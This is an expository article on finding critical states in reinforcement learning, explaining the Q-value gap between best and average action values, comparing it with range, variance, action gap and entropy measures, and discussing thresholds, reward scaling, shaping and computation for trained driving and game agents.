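# Critical states in reinforcement learning: using the gap between best and average Q-values to find high-stakes decisions

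## Why examine only some of an agent's decisions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers use this method to train programs that play video games, steer simulated cars and move robot arms. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent might meet. In many systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can work out the rule just by reading the network's weights.

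A critical state is a situation where the choice of action greatly affects what happens next. The argument for focusing on critical states is that anyone judging a policy has limited time, which is better spent there than on the many situations where almost any action would do. Agents often compute Q-values, which estimate how good each action is, so one way to look for critical states with little extra computation is to measure how far the best Q-value in a state exceeds the average.

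### What an average score leaves out

A person couldn't check every state an agent might face, even in an old arcade game. The Pac-Man maze in *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) has 1,293 distinct locations, so Pac-Man and four ghosts could occupy them in 1,293 to the fifth power ways, or about 3.6 million billion, before counting which pellets remain. Many of those arrangements never come up in play, but the rest are still far too many for a person to examine. A driving task with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many possible states.

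The usual substitute is a summary figure, such as a win rate or a count of miles without an accident. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how little such a figure can reveal. They trained two neural-network policies to steer a car through simulated highway traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The first crashed about once every 700 time steps and the second about once every 640. These rates are similar, yet the second policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle. The simulated car could steer but not brake, and every other car was slower, so many crashes were unavoidable under any policy. Those crashes count against both policies and probably hide part of the difference between them.

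The other obvious option is to watch the agent at work, but this is slow. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Someone who watches the recording learns almost nothing about how the car would respond if another vehicle cut into its lane. The situations that worry passengers are mostly rare, so they seldom appear in ordinary footage.

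In the video game Pong, where two paddles bat a ball back and forth, the agent's choice of move matters more at some moments than at others. While the ball travels towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle up or down, or leave it alone, and still have time to get back into position. When the ball has almost reached the agent's paddle, a move in the wrong direction loses the point. Huang and colleagues draw the same contrast with highway driving. When no other vehicle is nearby, a car can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly within its lane with little consequence. If the vehicle directly in front brakes hard, the car must slow down at once. Even a long record of good driving on an empty road doesn't show how the car will behave in that situation.

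### The basic vocabulary, with a worked example

Turning this intuition into something a computer can calculate requires some standard terms from the field. The usual textbook for them is *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018).

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is something it can do there. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward. The policy, written π, assigns each state either a single action or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by one step counts as 9.

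In an invented example, a car has two decisions left before its exit. On the open road, it can stay in its lane or move to an empty one, and neither choice earns an immediate reward. If it moves over, it reaches the exit at the next step whatever it does, for a reward of 10. If it stays, the vehicle in front brakes hard. The car can then brake, which also gets it to the exit for a reward of 10, or hold its speed, which causes a crash and a reward of −10. The discount factor is 0.9.

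The Q-value of an action in a state, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy π. When the vehicle in front brakes, the Q-value of braking is 10 and that of holding speed is −10, because the episode ends after either action. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return from following the policy from that state, so it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the policy brakes nine times in ten, the value of this state is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

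The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Here braking has an advantage of 2 and holding speed has one of −18. Advantages compare an action with what the policy already does, so braking has a small advantage because this policy brakes most of the time. Comparing the best action with a random one gives a better measure of how much is at stake in the state itself. Choosing between braking and holding speed with equal probability has an expected return of 0, which is 10 worse than braking.

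### Whose future the values describe

A Q-value always includes an assumption about what the agent does later. In the definition above, the agent follows its own policy π, flaws included:

Q^π(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Optimal Q-values are instead based on the agent taking the best action at every later step, so the largest Q-value in s′ replaces the weighted sum. The two sets of values are equal if the agent already acts optimally, but otherwise they can differ greatly, as the open-road decision shows.

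| What the agent does when the vehicle in front brakes | Q-value of staying in lane | Q-value of moving over | Expected loss from a random choice on the open road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brakes (optimal) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Brakes nine times in ten | 7.2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Never brakes | −9 | 9 | 9 |

The choice of lane doesn't matter for an optimal driver, because it can still avoid a crash by braking later. If the driver never brakes, choosing a lane is its last chance to avoid a crash, and choosing at random lowers the expected return by 9 compared with the best lane. The road, cars and rewards are the same in every row, so whether the open road is a critical state depends on which policy the Q-values describe.

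Both kinds of value can help someone inspect an agent. The agent's own values identify decisions that matter given how the agent will actually behave afterwards, while optimal values identify decisions that would matter even if an optimal policy took over at the next step. The two are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues, for example, label their values with the policy's symbol, π, but their equations take a maximum over the next action, which defines optimal values. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use values that depend on the policy and conclude that a state's criticality changes during training because the policy and its Q-values change. A list of critical states therefore describes one version of an agent and can become outdated after further training, even if the task stays the same.

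### The 2018 proposal

Huang and colleagues proposed showing a person only the states where acting randomly leads to a much worse result than acting optimally. They measure this difference with the Q-value gap, which is the highest Q-value in a state minus the average over all actions. A state counts as critical when its gap exceeds a chosen threshold, and the person then looks at what the agent does in the critical states.

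Huang and colleagues wanted critical states to help people make two decisions. The first is whether to use an agent. Suppose a self-driving car's critical states include a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk, and the car stops in each. Stopping at the empty crosswalk is plainly wrong, so a prospective passenger might decline the ride. The second decision is when to take over from an agent already in use. Another passenger might accept the same car but notice that its critical states include no pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and so be ready to take the wheel when one steps out. This second use is harder for the passenger, who has to think of the missing situation unprompted. The researchers tested the approach on people recruited online, and they concede that it puts a considerable mental burden on the user, who must also know the task.

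This approach assumes that in most states the outcome is similar whatever the agent does, and that the exceptions are few enough to examine. That is plausible for Pong but may not hold for every task. In earlier work, Torrey and Taylor plotted how much the choice of action mattered at each step of a typical episode in two tasks. In Pac-Man, where one move can lose the game or earn a large reward, the plot has periodic peaks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and no single move wins or loses. The importance of states still rises and falls, but a short list of decisive moments would describe Mountain Car less well than Pac-Man.

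### Where the idea came from

Researchers compared Q-values within a state before they used the comparison to inspect agents. Torrey and Taylor trace their version, the highest Q-value minus the lowest, to Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. By their account, Clouse used it to approximate how confident a learner was, and the calculation relied on the learner's own half-formed estimates. Torrey and Taylor instead used a fully trained agent's estimates and treated the difference as the importance of the state. They argued that in this setting it is a better measure of importance than of confidence. What the difference measures therefore depends on how good the estimates are.

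Torrey and Taylor studied how a trained agent, the teacher, should advise a student learning the same task when it may suggest an action only a fixed number of times. Students ought to benefit most from early advice, so the simplest teacher gives all its advice at the start. Torrey and Taylor observed that games have "calmer and tenser moments", so their alternative teacher gives advice only when a state's importance reaches a threshold. The scarce resource is the student's patience here and the inspector's time in Huang and colleagues' work, but the reasoning is almost the same. The Pong intuition also appeared in print before 2018. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) observed that interfering with an agent has no consequence when the ball is far from the paddle but can lose the agent the point when the ball is close.

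In the same year as Huang and colleagues, Amir and Amir made a related proposal. They used Torrey and Taylor's measure of importance to choose moments for short video summaries of an agent's behaviour. In their driving example, which turn to take in a city hardly matters if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a highway exit can mean a long delay. Unlike the example of the braking car, this one involves no danger. A decision can be critical in this sense merely because a mistake leads to a much worse outcome, and the reward function determines which outcomes count as bad.

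In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2018) named the property "criticality", scored it from 0 to 1, and linked it to the variance of the optimal Q-values across actions. They compared it to a driving instructor who says "watch out" without saying what to do. An agent usually updates its estimate for one state from its estimate for a state some steps later. Someone has to choose a number of steps large enough to limit errors from the later estimate but small enough to limit noise. To speed up learning, Spielberg and Azaria let the agent skip stretches of low criticality and update from the next point where a choice mattered. In a small shooting game, where criticality was 1 before the shot and 0 once the bullet was in flight, their agent reached an average score of zero after about 100 episodes, against about 1,400 for ordinary Q-learning. However,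 the experimenters set the criticality values themselves, and the game had an obvious right answer. The experiment gives evidence of how useful it is to know the critical states, but doesn't show how an agent or a person would find them in a harder task.

Later work moved towards computing criticality from what the agent has learned. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) used the variance of the Q-values to identify states where a learning agent should stop experimenting and take the action it currently rates highest. They also suggested using those states to briefly explain the agent's behaviour. However, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still presents criticality as a person's estimate of how much the consequences of the available actions differ.

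### Criticality in traffic research

In road safety engineering, criticality means how close a traffic situation is to a collision. The best-known measure is time to collision, the time left before two vehicles hit each other if both keep their present speed and course. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Unlike criticality in reinforcement learning, this is calculated from positions and speeds, without a policy, reward or Q-value.

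The braking vehicle on the highway would score high on both kinds of measure, so it is easy to overlook that one name covers two different things. In other situations the two scores can differ. When a car passes the last point at which it can take its exit, the Q-values of turning off and driving on can be far apart even if the road is empty and no collision is in prospect. The reverse happens in the simulator of Huang and colleagues, where the car cannot brake and some crashes are inevitable. A second before such a crash, the time to collision is very short, but every steering angle leads to much the same result, so the gap in Q-values is close to zero.

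## How is the gap defined, and how does it differ from other measures of importance?

Computing the Q-value gap takes one subtraction. If a state s offers n actions, the gap is

G(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − (1/n) × Σ Q(s, a)

A state is critical when G(s) exceeds the chosen threshold t. The car behind the braking vehicle has two actions, worth 10 and −10, so the gap is 10 and the state is critical for any threshold below 10.

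The second term is a plain average, so it gives every action the same weight, however rarely the agent takes it. It is the agent's expected return if it picks one action at random, with equal probability, and then goes back to its usual policy. The gap is therefore the expected loss in return from picking that action at random instead of taking the best one. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the actions are equally good. Huang and colleagues informally describe critical states as those where a few actions have high Q-values and most have mediocre or low ones. The gap is large in such states because the many poor actions pull the average far below the maximum.

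### Optimal values or the policy's own

What the agent does after the die roll depends on which Q-values go into the formula. With optimal values, written Q*, it acts perfectly from the next step on. The value of the state, V*(s), then equals the highest Q-value, because an optimal agent takes the best action. The best action therefore has an advantage of zero and any worse one has a negative advantage. Averaging over the actions gives

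mean advantage = mean of Q*(s, a) − max of Q*(s, a) = −G(s)

When the Q-values are optimal, the gap equals the negative of the mean advantage. This is the average return lost by taking one uniformly random action and then acting optimally.

With the policy's own values, V^π(s) can be lower than the highest Q-value, because the policy may sometimes choose badly. The gap then splits into two parts:

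G(s) = [max of Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)] + [V^π(s) − mean of Q^π(s, a)]

The first bracket is the policy-weighted loss, the expected return lost when the agent follows its own policy instead of taking the best action. The second is minus the mean advantage, the expected return lost when a random action replaces the agent's own. Suppose the car brakes nine times in ten. The value of the state is then 8, so the first bracket is 2 and the second is 8. Replacing the car's action with a random one would therefore lower the expected return by 8, less than the gap of 10. If the car already chose at random, the second bracket would be zero and the first would equal the whole gap.

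Huang and colleagues use the policy's symbol in their equations, but the equations define optimal values. If those values are exact, every agent on the same task has the same critical states. People could still use the list to spot an agent that takes the wrong action in a critical state, but no agent's list could omit a state that another's included. Yet Huang and colleagues wanted people to notice such omissions, for example a car that doesn't regard stopping at a red light as critical. Lists can differ in this way only if the values belong to the agent, either because they describe its own later behaviour or because they are its imperfect estimates of the optimal values. The policy's own values therefore suit the purpose of the 2018 proposal better than the optimal values in its equations.

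Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same choice when they defined a related measure, the loss from several random actions in a row. They saw an advantage in optimal values, which depend only on the environment, but rejected them because using them requires first finding an optimal or nearly optimal policy, which can itself be intractable.

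### The alternatives

The Q-value range is the highest Q-value minus the lowest:

R(s) = max of Q(s, a) − min of Q(s, a)

The difference between the best and worst Q-values measures how much expected return the agent would lose by taking the worst action, instead of the average loss from a random one. Amir and Amir used this difference to select clips for their video summaries, but warned that it may make little sense in states with many actions, since the agent would never consider the worst of them. They suggested variance or regret as replacements.

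Karino and colleagues arrived at the variance of the Q-values by asking how much an action settles about the return. Before the agent acts, its return is uncertain for two reasons: it hasn't yet picked an action, and chance plays a part in what follows. Once it has picked one, only the second kind of uncertainty remains. They defined the importance of a state as the variance of the return before the choice, minus the average variance that remains after it. A standard identity, the law of total variance, reduces this difference to the variance of the expected returns of the actions:

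Var(s) = (1/n) × Σ [Q(s, a) − mean of Q(s, a)]²

The equal weights 1/n come from treating all actions as equally likely. If every action in a state leads to a fair coin toss between a return of 10 and one of −10, the return has a variance of 100 but every Q-value is 0. The state's importance is then zero, as it should be, because the agent can't influence the coin. The gap and the range are also zero.

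Spielberg and Azaria originally described criticality as proportional to the variance of the optimal Q-values. Their 2022 paper, *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, loosened this definition. It treats criticality as a person's estimate between 0 and 1 and requires only that it be zero when the variance is zero and above zero otherwise. The gap and the range also satisfy this rule, which identifies the states that don't matter but doesn't rank the others. In 2025, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues again used variance, this time of a network's Q-values.

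Another possible measure of importance is the best Q-value minus the second best. Researchers often call this difference the "action gap", which is easy to confuse with the Q-value gap. The action gap measures how much expected return the agent loses by taking the second-best action instead of the best, and it does not depend on the values of the worse actions.

Other measures use the policy's probabilities instead of its values. Policy entropy is

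H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) × log π(a | s)

The entropy of a policy at a given state, measured with natural logarithms, ranges from 0, when the policy always takes the same action, to log n, when it takes all n actions equally often. Huang and colleagues offered a second definition based on this measure, in which a state is critical when its entropy falls below a threshold. Computing entropy doesn't require Q-values, and *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses it for that reason to score which examples of behaviour to show. The paper's text describes the score as negative entropy, but its formula is for ordinary entropy, so the sign must be flipped for low-entropy states to score high.

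Entropy can't distinguish critical states if a policy always takes the same action in a given state, as policies from ordinary training often do. The entropy is then zero everywhere, so every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using soft actor-critic, a training method that rewards the agent for acting randomly as well as for its return, so the agent learns to strongly favor particular actions only where this increases its return enough. Even so, they found Q-values more reliable, because their policies could raise entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator clips all commands above a limit to the same maximum, a policy can spread its probability over many of those commands without making the agent's behavior any less predictable.

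Lin and colleagues, in their 2017 work on attacks, subtracted the lowest action probability from the highest. Grushin and colleagues object that this difference doesn't indicate how severe a mistake would be. An agent can be almost certain of its choice even when the alternatives are only slightly worse. Grushin and colleagues still adapted the measure as a quick score, using the difference between the highest and lowest log-probabilities for an agent that outputs probabilities and the Q-value range for one that outputs Q-values.

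The most recent of these measures multiplies the range by a second term. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, argue that a large range matters less when the policy is spread almost evenly over several good actions than when one action is clearly superior. They tried four kinds of multiplier:

- the Q-value of the chosen action minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the Q-values
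- the size of the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between the Q-value of an action and the reward plus the discounted Q-value at the next step
- confidence, calculated as 1 − H(s) / log n
- proximity to the goal, calculated from V(s), either as a position between the lowest and highest known values or as a ratio to the value of the final state

### Three states compared

The table below gives scores for three invented states with four actions each. Some measures use action probabilities, which here come from a softmax policy that takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/2). The divisor, 2, is the policy's temperature, and raising it makes the policy more random.

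| Measure | State A: 10, 10, 10, 0 | State B: 10, 0, 0, 0 | State C: 10, 6, 6, 6 | Order, most critical first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3 | B, C, A |
| Q-value range | 10 | 10 | 4 | A and B tied, C |
| Variance | 18.75 | 18.75 | 3 | A and B tied, C |
| Best minus second best | 0 | 10 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Policy entropy (low means critical) | 1.11 | 0.12 | 0.92 | B, C, A |
| Highest minus lowest probability | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.61 | B, C, A |
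| Range × confidence | 2.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 | B, A, C |

One of the four actions in state A loses 10, compared with three of the four in state B. A random choice therefore loses three times as much on average in B, so the gap there is three times as large. The range is the same in both states because it uses only the highest and lowest values. The variance is also the same, because the differences from the average in B are those in A with their signs reversed, and squaring removes the signs.

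States A and C are harder to rank. In C every wrong action lowers the return by 4, while in A one action lowers it by 10 and the others lose nothing. A random choice therefore loses 3 on average in C and 2.5 in A, so C has a slightly larger gap. A has a much larger range and variance because its worst action is much worse. Someone who expects frequent, random errors has reason to look at C first, while someone who can't tolerate a loss of 10 would start with A. Best minus second best gives A a score of zero because its three good actions tie, even though the fourth loses 10.

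Entropy gives the same order as the gap in this table, but only because of the temperature. At a temperature of 20 instead of 2, the entropies are 1.37 for A, 1.36 for B and 1.38 for C, so A overtakes C. Taking logarithms of the probabilities also changes the result. For a softmax policy, the highest log-probability minus the lowest equals the Q-value range divided by the temperature, which is 5 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. The two scores that Grushin and colleagues used would therefore differ only by a constant factor if their agent's probabilities came from a softmax over its Q-values. Agents trained to output probabilities directly may not meet this condition.

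Multiplying the range by confidence separates A from B, as F and colleagues intended, but it leaves A ahead of C. When the agent takes the best action, their first multiplier is the gap divided by the standard deviation. Multiplying the range by it instead gives 5.8 for A, 17.3 for B and 6.9 for C, the same order as the gap.

In their experiments, F and colleagues preferred proximity to the goal. They collected episodes from the whole course of training, good and bad, and ranked each by its average score per step. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the top five episodes by range alone earned an average reward of about 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. The top five by range times goal proximity averaged 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm upwards, the improvement was small, from 70 steps to 68.8.

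These results show that the combined score is good at finding successful episodes, which was the aim, but they are weak evidence that it finds decisions that matter. States close to success have high values, and the multiplier raises the scores of high-value states. When the multiplier is the state's position between the lowest and highest values, a state where the agent usually fails gets a score near zero, even if one action there could still lead to success.

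### A case where variance and loss disagree

In the four-action table, the gap distinguishes two states that variance does not. Grushin and colleagues give an example where variance ranks two states in the wrong order. In their first state, the policy's action earns 100 and the other 20 actions each earn −100. In the second, the 21 actions earn −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100, and the policy takes the best one. An agent that departs from the policy loses far more in the first state, but the variance is about 1,814 in the first and 3,667 in the second.

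They put the losses at 200 and 100. The first figure is an average over only the 20 actions that differ from the policy's, while the second is an average over all 21. Averaging over all 21 in both states, as the gap does, gives 190.5 and 100. Leaving out the best action in both gives 200 and 105. The first state has the larger loss either way. The range is 200 in both states, so it doesn't distinguish them.

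The cause is easier to see if each action's loss is the amount by which its Q-value falls short of the best. The gap is the average loss, and the variance of the Q-values is

variance = average squared loss − gap²

The variance of the losses equals the average squared loss minus the squared gap. In the first state, this is about 38,095 − 36,281 = 1,814. The variance is small because nearly every action is equally disastrous, and variance measures only how unequal the losses are. In the second state, the losses are smaller but more varied, so the variance is larger, at 13,667 − 10,000 = 3,667.

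If a share p of the actions tie for best and the rest are worse by R, the gap is (1 − p) × R and the variance is p × (1 − p) × R². As good actions become scarcer, the gap keeps rising, but the variance peaks when half the actions are good and then falls. Variance is therefore least suited to states where only one of many actions works, which are the states Huang and colleagues had in mind.

### How the number of actions affects the gap

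The range limits the values the gap can take. Let R be the range in a state with n actions, and again let each action's loss be how far its Q-value falls below the best one. The gap is the sum of the losses divided by n.

The worst action has a loss of exactly R, and no other loss is negative, so the sum is at least R. The best action has a loss of zero, and each of the other n − 1 losses is at most R, so the sum is at most (n − 1) × R. Dividing by n gives

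R/n ≤ G(s) ≤ (n − 1)/n × R

The gap reaches the lower limit when all actions but one tie for best, as in state A, and the upper limit when all actions but one tie for worst, as in state B. With two actions, both limits equal R/2, so the gap is always half the range and the two measures rank all states identically. With four actions, the gap can be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the range. With 21 actions and a range of 200, it can be anywhere from 9.5 to 190.5, and the first state from Grushin and colleagues is at the upper limit.

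Because of the lower limit, one disastrous action counts for less as the number of alternatives grows. If one action loses 100 and all the others are equally good, the gap is 25 with four actions, 5 with 20 and 1 with 100. Each figure is the correct expected loss from a random choice, which is less likely to hit the disaster when there are more alternatives. But with a threshold of 10, the state would count as critical only in the first case, although the disaster is just as bad in the other two. The variance also falls, from 1,875 to 475 to 99, while the range stays at 100.

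The gap also depends on how the designer has divided the agent's behaviour into actions. If state B gains a second button that does the same as its one good action, the values become 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the gap falls from 7.5 to 6. If the extra button duplicates a bad action instead, the gap rises to 8. In both cases the task is unchanged and the range is still 10, but best minus second best drops from 10 to 0 when the extra button duplicates the good action. Duplicating every action the same number of times leaves the average, and so the gap, unchanged.

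Exact duplicates are easy to find and merge, but near-duplicates are harder to avoid when actions are continuous, such as steering. Huang and colleagues note that the gap applies to continuous actions once someone has divided them into a finite set, and the division affects the result. Suppose a car can steer at −30, −15, 0, 15 or 30 degrees, and only driving straight ahead is safe. If that action has a value of 10 and the others have a value of 0, the gap is 8. If the designer adds settings at −5 and 5 degrees, which are also safe and have a value of 10, the gap drops to 5.7. Weighting each setting by the width of the steering range it represents would reduce the effect, but the gap would no longer use the plain average in the 2018 formula.

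### Reward scale and the choice of threshold

A Q-value is a sum of discounted rewards, so multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q-value by c. This also multiplies the gap and the range by c and the variance by c², but it doesn't change the agent's best actions. If the designer counts rewards in hundredths, a gap of 3 becomes 300, so a threshold is meaningful only for the reward function it was chosen for.

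Thresholds therefore don't carry over between tasks. In the version of Pac-Man that Amir and Amir used, an ordinary pellet earns 10 points and a ghost earns 200. In Pong, winning or losing a point changes the score by 1. With a threshold of 5, a choice between eating one pellet and eating none could count as critical in Pac-Man, while a decision that determines who wins the next point in Pong would not.

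The discount factor also affects the size of the gap, because a consequence that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ to the power k. For the driver that never brakes, the gap on the open road is 9 when γ is 0.9 and would be 5 if γ were 0.5, even though the crash is just as certain and just as close.

Adding a constant to every reward has a less regular effect on the gap. If all the actions in a state lead to episodes of equal length, their Q-values shift equally and the gap stays the same. Otherwise, the gap can change. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, but one ends the episode immediately and the other leads to one more step. With γ at 0.9, adding 1 to every reward makes them worth 11 and 11.9, which raises the gap from 0 to 0.45.

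Instead of using a fixed threshold, Karino and colleagues counted the top 10 per cent of states as critical. In tasks with too many states to score, they ranked recently visited ones. This rule gives the same list whatever the scale of the rewards, but it also finds the same share of critical states in every task, even one where no decision matters much. They report that varying the share from 5 to 50 per cent made no significant difference to how fast an agent learned in their two larger tasks. However, a person who has to look through the critical states would have ten times as many to check at 50 per cent as at 5 per cent.

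Restricting scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't determine the right threshold either. Spielberg and Azaria concede that the choice isn't obvious when criticality varies continuously. They suggest choosing a threshold that leaves a sufficiently large part of the state space below it, but acknowledge that this only rules out inefficient thresholds and doesn't guarantee a good one.

### Reward shaping

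Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, a practice known as reward shaping. One form of it leaves the gap exactly as it was. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, terms in successive discounted bonuses cancel. The first bonus contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the state in which the agent is now choosing. Every Q-value in that state therefore falls by Φ(s₀). With a potential of 4, the values in state B become 6, −4, −4 and −4. Their average is −1.5, and the gap is still 7.5. The range, the variance and the difference between best and second best don't change either. The argument holds for optimal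 values and for those of any fixed policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this form of shaping in 1999 because it preserves the optimal policy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they also proved that other added rewards may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policy but changes the gap, so two reward functions with the same optimal policy can give different critical states at the same threshold.

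Shaping does change the 2025 measure when its multiplier is proximity to the goal. The range stays the same, but the multiplier uses V(s), which falls by Φ(s). For an optimal agent in state B, V(s) drops from 10 to 6, and it shifts by different amounts in states with other potentials. Two designers who shape the same task differently can therefore get different rankings from this measure, even when their agents behave identically.

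## How is the gap computed for a trained agent?

The formula for the gap scores one state at a time. To turn it into a short list for a person to look at, someone also has to choose which states to score and which of the high scorers to show. Huang and colleagues used this procedure for each of their driving policies:

1. Let the policy drive for 10,000 time steps and record the states.
2. In each state, read the Q-values of the possible actions from the critic, the network that learned to estimate values alongside the policy.
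3. Subtract the average Q-value from the highest.
4. Keep the 10 per cent of states with the largest gaps, which leaves 1,000.
5. Divide these into ten clusters of similar states.
6. Show the state with the largest gap in each cluster.

The person then watches what the car does in ten situations. With 200 steering options per state, the second step takes 2 million evaluations of the critic. The procedure needs no more training and no driving beyond the first 10,000 steps.

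### Why the states need clustering

A dangerous situation usually lasts for many time steps. If a car spends 20 steps closing in on a slower vehicle, the Q-value gap may be large in all of them, and each state looks almost the same as the one before. Without clustering, the ten largest gaps could all come from a single near miss.

The clustering method, k-means++, first picks ten states as centres, favouring states far from those already picked. It assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between states using the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which it calculates its output. States with similar numbers there get similar outputs. Raw positions and speeds are a poor measure because two traffic scenes can differ in many details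 and still call for the same manoeuvre.

With this choice, an inspector may miss cases where the network confuses two situations. If the network can't tell an empty crosswalk from an occupied one, the two scenes produce similar numbers and probably land in the same cluster, so the inspector sees only one of them. Clustering also requires access to the inside of the network, unlike the scores, which Huang and colleagues describe as suitable for black-box policies because they depend only on outputs. Someone without that access could cluster the raw observations instead.

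### What the 10 per cent rule implies

Like the rule of Karino and colleagues, the fourth step has the drawback of returning the same number of states, here 1,000, regardless of how many decisions matter. If only 1 per cent of the recorded states are important, 900 of the 1,000 returned are unimportant, and some clusters may contain no important states. If 30 per cent are important, the step leaves out 2,000 of them.

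This makes some of the results hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues regard a false positive, a state on the agent's list that a person doesn't consider critical, as a sign that the agent has misunderstood the task, and they point out two among the critical states of their less trained policy. But a harmless state can also be listed only to fill the quota. Showing the gap beside each state would help to separate these cases, since states listed only to fill the quota have a much smaller gap than those at the top.

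A scene such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk may be missing from the list because the critic gave it a small gap or because it never occurred in the recording. At one crash per 700 time steps, a recording of 10,000 steps contains about 14 crashes, so it probably includes few examples of any rarer event. An inspector can check a particular scene by setting it up in the simulator and computing its gap.

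Karino and colleagues applied their rule during training, while the Q-values were still changing, and recalculated the cut-off every 1,000 steps from the latest 1,000 states. A state could therefore stop being critical even if its score stayed the same, because the agent had started visiting states with higher scores.

### What the agent has to provide

The second step assumes that the agent has a critic that rates individual actions. Other agents provide different things, and the calculation changes accordingly.

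| What the agent provides | How to score a state | Work for n actions |
|---|---|---|
| A Q-network | Subtract the average output from the highest | One pass through the network |
| A critic beside a policy | Give the critic each action in turn, then subtract | n evaluations |
| Only a state-value function | Simulate each action for one step, then subtract | n simulated steps and n evaluations |
| Only action probabilities | Calculate the policy entropy | One pass through the network |

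A Q-network takes in a state and returns a Q-value for every action at once. It usually learns from the highest Q-value in the next state, so its outputs approximate optimal values. Karino and colleagues used one for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. States where the paddle had to move towards the ball scored high, while a state where the paddle was already in position scored low because the agent would return the ball whatever it did next.

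A critic trained alongside a policy usually takes a state and one action, and estimates the return from taking that action and then following the policy. Some methods train two critics and use the lower estimate for each action, because a single critic tends to rate actions too highly. The gap should then be the highest of these lower estimates minus their average.

Some agents learn only V(s), the value of a state, which doesn't compare actions. Huang and colleagues suggest simulating each action for one step to fill in the missing Q-values:

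Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × V(s′)

For the driver who brakes nine times in ten, staying in lane leads to a state worth 8 and moving over leads to one worth 10. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9 gives 7.2 and 9, the same Q-values as before. This method needs a simulator that can return to the same state and try each action from there, so a recording of the drive isn't enough. If chance affects the next state, one trial per action may also give misleading Q-values.

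If the agent provides only probabilities, entropy is the remaining option. With a handful of actions, it is a short sum. The driving policies of Huang and colleagues spread their probability over a continuous range of actions as a mixture of four bell curves, which has no exact entropy formula. Entropy in such cases is usually estimated by drawing many actions from the policy and averaging −log π(a | s).

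### Maximum-entropy training

Ordinary training often leaves a policy with zero entropy in every state, because it favours the best action even when that action's Q-value is only slightly higher than the others. Huang and colleagues therefore used soft actor-critic, a form of maximum-entropy training.

A policy trained this way maximises

expected value of Σ γ^t × [ r + α × H(s) ]

where r and H(s) are the reward and the policy's entropy at step t, and α is the temperature, which sets how much entropy is worth relative to reward. As Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, explain, training pushes the policy towards a softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). With α at 2, the policy would choose between actions worth 10 and 9.99 almost by coin toss, taking the better one 50.1 per cent of the time. Between actions worth 10 and −10,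 it would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 choices.

Huang and colleagues present their approach as suited to any policy trained with an entropy bonus, but only the entropy definition depends on that bonus. The Q-value gap can distinguish important states even when the policy is deterministic, as long as a critic has learned the values of the actions the policy doesn't take.

Entropy thresholds are also hard to transfer. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the paper on the method that Huang and colleagues used, reports experiments in which small rewards made the policy almost uniformly random and large rewards made it almost deterministic. Haarnoja and colleagues later adjusted the temperature automatically, so that average entropy met a target while entropy in individual states could vary. Low entropy then indicates that a decision matters more than the agent's other decisions, but it is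 a poor measure of how much return is at stake.

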